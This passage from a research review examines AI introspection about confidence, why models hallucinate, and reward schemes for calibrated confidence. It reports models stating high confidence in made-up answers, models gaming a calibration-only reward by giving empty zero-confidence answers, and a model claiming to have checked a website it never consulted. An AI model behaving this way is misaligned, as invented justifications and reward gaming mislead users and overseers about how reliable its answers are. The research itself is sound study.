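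Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now report a fever correctly, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

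They repeated the temperature task with four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it.

A model's confidence report can meet one of the two definitions but not the other. Suppose a model answers "David Fincher" and says it is 80 percent confident. If it says so only because questions about famous films are usually easy, the report meets neither definition. If the model instead privately drafts ten answers, finds that eight name Fincher, and reports 80 percent, the definitions lead to different conclusions. Comșa and Shanahan say that a procedure much like this would count as introspection. It would not meet the stricter definition, because a user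 could draw ten answers from the same model and count them using the same amount of computation.

The model might instead use a signal that it computed while answering. That would satisfy the light definition if the signal caused an accurate report. It would satisfy the strict definition only if no outsider could match the report's accuracy with as little computation, for example by giving the question and answer to another model.

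The 80 percent could also describe how often the model gives an answer. If the model would name Fincher in 80 percent of samples, the number is accurate in that sense even if such answers are right only half the time. A model could therefore have special access to its own uncertainty and still predict its errors no better than another model does. Xiao's experiment tests whether a model has special access to whether its answers are correct, while Binder's test with the animals is closer to testing for access to the answer distribution. Kumaran found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right, so researchers could also test whether another model predicts those decisions equally well.

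The strict definition is more useful for deciding whether to ask the model at all, because it measures what the model's report adds to outside evidence. But it has the odd consequence that Llama could stop counting as introspective, without changing at all, if someone invented a better way to predict its errors using less compute.

### The comparison with people

People, too, partly infer how confident they are. Singh and colleagues cite 1997 work by Koriat indicating that people can judge how well they have memorised something from cues such as familiarity, rather than by accessing the memory itself. They also cite Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with the models that detected an injection and then guessed "apple".

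A model that relies on cues may still have special access to its own uncertainty, because the cues may be private. A quiz contestant may be confident because a name feels familiar, which the audience can't feel. The signal for unknown names in Gemma 2 could be a similar cue. It would give the model special access if it made the model's reports more accurate than what an outsider could infer from the question.

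It would therefore be unfair to say that a model's confidence isn't introspection just because the model infers it. A fair comparison would give a human contestant the same test, with model B replaced by a friend who had studied thousands of the contestant's past answers, and the contestant might not always do better than the friend.

### Confidence without special access

A confidence estimate can be reliable without special access, and an outsider's estimate is sometimes better than the model's own. Xiao and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3 8B on graded answers from eight models. It predicted Llama 3 70B's correctness on MMLU better than Llama's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher. It was also better calibrated about Qwen3 32B than that model was about itself (an ECE of 0.029 against 0.073), although it had not been trained on any of Qwen3 32B's answers. A record of past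 results can be more accurate than a subject's own impression, as it would be for the patient in Sosa's eye exam.

If a model's stated confidence depends only on the kind of question it was asked, the model isn't reporting a state that it observes, and another model can give the same estimate. Agreement between the two would add little, because both could be relying on the same general pattern. By contrast, a witness who says she is 80 percent sure that a car was red may be drawing on a memory that nobody else has.

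An estimate based on a model's record or its similarity to other models is least reliable when the model behaves differently from what these suggest, for example just after further training. Binder and colleagues tested such a case for simple behaviours. They changed GPT-4o's responses by training it on answers from Claude, but did not retrain it to predict itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent.

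Researchers could run a similar experiment on confidence by teaching a model 500 randomly chosen birthdays, without training it to state a confidence, and then asking it about those birthdays and 500 others from the same source. Another model, given the original model's earlier record but not the list of taught birthdays, couldn't tell the two groups apart. If the original model stated higher confidence only for the birthdays it had learned, its confidence would depend on information that the other model lacked.

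## Training experiments that reward guessing or honest confidence

What developers reward partly determines how readily a model guesses and how much confidence it states. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual training and testing encourage guessing. Other researchers have instead trained models with rewards for accurate confidence. The models' stated confidence usually becomes more accurate, but what they have learned is less clear.

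### Why a base model makes things up

Kalai and colleagues begin with base models. They compare producing true statements with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is true. Suppose half the statements in this task come from the training text and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can do the task if it counts a statement as true whenever it gives that statement a probability above a certain cut-off. If the model makes many mistakes at this, it must also produce many falsehoods:

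share of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes) − *V*/*E* − δ.

*V* and *E* are the numbers of plausible true and false statements, and the cut-off is 1/*E*. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text. Log loss keeps δ small for the same reason that it calibrates a base model's answers.

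Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern. If a fraction *s* of the *N* birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then with a probability of at least 99 percent

share of false output ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

The reasoning uses an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the birthday statements appear only once, about 20 percent of further statements would concern people whose birthdays the text has not given. A calibrated model names dates for such people as often as further text would, but the text it learned from does not contain the right ones. The bound is about 18 percent minus δ when *N* is 100 million and about 8 percent minus δ when *N* is one million.

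The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that one person's birthday reveals nothing about another's. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if either of the first two assumptions fails. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework, from 2024, does not define truth separately from the training text. In that version, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer version separates true statements from false ones but still assumes that everything in the training text is true.

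A finished chatbot could still avoid errors. A program that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never say anything false. The theorem doesn't apply to such a program because it would be a badly calibrated model of ordinary text. Post-training could make a model behave more like this program, and Kalai and colleagues say grading is why it hasn't done so more fully.

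### Why grading rewards guessing

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being right about a birthday. If a right answer scores 1 point, and wrong answers and abstentions score 0, guessing scores 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer instead loses a third of a point, guessing scores 0.1 − 0.9/3 = −0.2 on average, so the model should abstain.

Guessing can raise a model's test score enough to change its ranking. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that abstains when unsure scores 60. The model that always guesses scores 64 on average if wrong answers carry no penalty, and 52 if each loses a third of a point. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

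They don't think more special tests for false answers would help much, because developers care most about the main benchmarks. They would instead have those benchmarks include a threshold for how confident a model should be before it answers. A model is behaviourally calibrated, in their terms, if it follows whatever threshold it is given, and testers can check this without asking the model how confident it is.

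One weakness is that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, as Kalai and colleagues accept in a summary on OpenAI's website. Evaluations affect models only through developers, who choose training methods that score well but can choose otherwise. Gemini's guessing rate fell sharply between two versions with almost no loss of accuracy.

The argument also doesn't explain why a model would overstate its confidence. Right-or-wrong grading gives a model a reason to answer when it has a 10 percent chance of being right, but no reason to write "95 percent" when someone asks how sure it is.

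Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole approach, arguing that it assumes a model that is uncertain and could decline to answer. In their view, a transformer (the design behind most language models) can only continue text, and its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not what the model knows. They conclude that only an outside check can eliminate false answers. In their experiments, a program prevented every false answer by checking each claim against a structured database and blocking any that failed.

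But "I don't know" is also a continuation of text, and training can make it more likely. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that this would be just another learned pattern. That may be so, but Kalai's proposal only requires that the pattern appear mainly where the answer would have been wrong. The unknown-name signal in Gemma 2 is one way a model could produce such a pattern. Ackermann and Emanuilov's database check closely resembles Kalai's example of a program that never outputs anything false. The check shows that checking works where the database covers the question, but it doesn't show that rewards make no difference elsewhere.

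### "Shameless guesses"

*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a 2026 post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, compares models with schoolchildren. A pupil who doesn't know who negotiated a land purchase could write "John Smith", which might have a 0.01 percent chance of being right. The guess couldn't lose marks, but most pupils would be too embarrassed to write it. Alexander argues that models have no such shame, and that they always guess because training rewards right guesses without punishing wrong ones, until post-training reduces this. He dislikes the word "hallucination" because it makes an ordinary human strategy sound like a bizarre malfunction.

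This description fits a model trained only to get answers right, but not a base model. Log loss does penalize wrong predictions, because any probability a model gives to "Smith" can't go to the word that actually comes next. And a base model's sampled answer often isn't what Alexander calls its "real best guess", as with "NYU" in the law-school example.

The account also doesn't explain the stated confidence. A pupil who wrote "John Smith" would admit in private that it was almost certainly wrong, whereas models often state 90 percent confidence or more in answers they have made up. Someone who guesses because there is no penalty should stop when the penalty is large, yet the models in RiskEval kept answering despite a 100-point penalty for errors. Alexander says that models in use follow strategies they learned in training. If they do so regardless of the current rewards and penalties, the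 guessing is more like a habit than the purposeful act that Owens describes.

Alexander argues that a model knows what it is doing when it makes things up, because features related to deception are active at the time. He first called such answers lies, but dropped the word because the model has no better answer to hide. The features might represent invention in general rather than specifically deception.

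### Paying for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward to include confidence. Their method, called RLCR, has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence *q*. The reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 90 percent confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81.

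If the answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model reports confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The best report is therefore *q* = *p*, which earns *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a 0.6 chance, an honest report earns 0.36 on average and a report of 100 percent earns 0.20. Switching to an answer with a 0.4 chance would earn at most 0.16 on average.

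Both parts of the reward are necessary. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which were perfectly calibrated but useless. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one can have the same effect. The average reward would then be −0.31 for honestly reporting confidence in an answer with a 0.3 chance of being correct, but 0 for giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. On a toy task of predicting random draws, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. This didn't happen on real questions, though the model was slightly less accurate than the one trained with the Brier penalty.

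The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers gave the model eight paragraphs per question, but removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions. They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both necessary paragraphs and on six other sets of questions. In one comparison, a separate classifier built from the same base model read the question and the trained model's solution, then estimated the chance that the solution was right.

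| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

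After correctness-only training, the model stated close to 100 percent confidence in almost every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with very little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On the other sets, RLCR's average error of 0.21 was still large, and its error varied widely between sets. It was 0.06 on one set of trivia questions and 0.34 on SimpleQA, where only 12 percent of its answers were right. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR was right 91 percent of the time but had an error of 0.30, so it must have been much too cautious. The correctness-only model had an error of only 0.09 on that set, because the questions happened to be easy enough to justify its constant high confidence.

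### Training reasoning and confidence separately

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that a combined reward makes the two goals interfere. If an overconfident model is right more often when it is more confident, training that lowers its average confidence can make its more confident responses rarer and so reduce its accuracy. This is consistent with Damani's proof, which concerns the best possible result rather than how training reaches it.

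DCPO uses a correctness reward to adjust only the reasoning and the answer, and a confidence reward to adjust only the stated confidence. The confidence target combines whether the answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. With Qwen3-8B on five sets of maths problems, DCPO improved on RLCR mainly in accuracy, averaging 60.8 percent compared with 56.5 percent, while its average ECE was 0.128 compared with 0.139.

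The confidence reward is flawed in theory because it penalises the absolute difference between the confidence and the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose six of eight attempts are right and the two parts of the target count equally, so the target is 0.875 for right answers and 0.375 for wrong ones. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would get the most reward by always reporting 0.875, although its chance of being right is 0.75.

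Wang and colleagues, who had found that reasoning models rarely state low confidence, retested RLCR and DCPO on the same model. This time RLCR showed no loss of accuracy. It got 65.3 percent of maths problems right, compared with 64.7 percent for DCPO and 64.2 percent for correctness-only training. DCPO was slightly better calibrated on maths and slightly worse on general questions. ReDoubt, which finishes training the reasoning before it trains the confidence, had a lower calibration error on general questions than either (0.24, against 0.31 for RLCR and 0.32 for DCPO). But when Damani and colleagues tried a similar two-stage method, it did worse than RLCR. Whether training reasoning and confidence separately helps seems to depend on training details that nobody has identified.

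### How confidence training fails

Wang and colleagues also identify a problem with all these methods. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on the responses it produces, so it teaches little about responses the model almost never gives. If a model writes "95 percent" 99 times out of 100 and "30 percent" once, training rarely tests "30 percent", even though that answer would have got a higher reward. They prove that the push towards a confidence value shrinks in proportion as the model writes that value less often.

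Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR reduced its calibration error, but the model kept using a few high confidence values and became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones during the run. Its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower. However, averaged over all the maths tests, AUROC was higher after RLCR (0.82) than before any training (0.72).

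Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples with a wide range of confidences before reinforcement learning begins. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the attempt's own result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 attempts are right, the right ones get a confidence of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The model learns confidence from all the attempts but reasoning only from the right ones. Starting RLCR from the resulting model reduced its ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning was less successful, and reduced AUROC on general questions from 0.66 to 0.61.

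Cacioli's experiment in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also failed for lack of low-confidence examples. It aimed to train Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single answer, a confidence that otherwise takes many samples to estimate. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. The preregistered plan kept only questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers.

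That rule removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. After training, AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy from 57 to 50 percent, and under the registered plan, the project was supposed to stop. Cacioli then dropped the rule and trained on all 2,000 questions, which raised AUROC to 0.77. A control model trained on shuffled confidences stayed at 0.50, so the improvement didn't come from practising the format.

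This later result is exploratory, and the model still lost accuracy. It almost always stated a confidence of either 5 or 95 percent. Answers marked 95 percent were right 77 percent of the time, and those marked 5 percent were right 22 percent of the time, so the model had learned to sort its answers by how likely they were to be right, but not to state accurate probabilities. Its training targets counted right answers, which requires an answer key, so it did not learn purely from its own consistency. A model that gave the same false answer ten times would have learned to state 5 percent.

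### What the trained number depends on

In Damani's experiment, the separate classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA using only the question and the written solution, so good calibration there did not require access to the model's own state. RLCR was clearly better on the other datasets, possibly because it used internal information the classifier lacked. Damani and colleagues note that differences in training could also explain the gap.

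Calibration can improve without any change to the model. Xu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for answers and confidences under five prompts, ranging from cautious to confident, and used graded examples to fit a small formula to combine the responses. On GSM8K, the expected calibration error fell from 0.22 with a single ordinary prompt to 0.03 with the formula.

The reward also makes it hard to tell a credence from a number chosen to maximize reward, since the Brier penalty is lowest on average when the model states the true chance. The two would differ only if someone changed the reward after training.

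Some indirect results suggest that the RLCR model's confidence responds to missing evidence. Its AUROC was 0.80 on a set of HotpotQA questions in which some lacked necessary paragraphs, and 0.69 on a set in which all the paragraphs were present, as one would expect if the model stated less confidence when paragraphs were missing. In one example, where all the paragraphs that gave an actor's nationality had been removed, the RLCR model answered "French" with 40 percent confidence and the base model answered "Italian" with 80 percent. But these results do not compare the same question with and without its evidence, so they don't show whether confidence falls as much as the chance of being right does when evidence is removed.

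The written analysis does not reliably explain where the confidence number comes from. When the researchers asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the RLCR model invented a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" and gave that answer 25 percent confidence, while the correctness-only model named a different wrong person with 100 percent confidence. The lower number was much more sensible. But the RLCR model justified it partly by saying that the society's website had no information about the winner, though it had never looked at the website.
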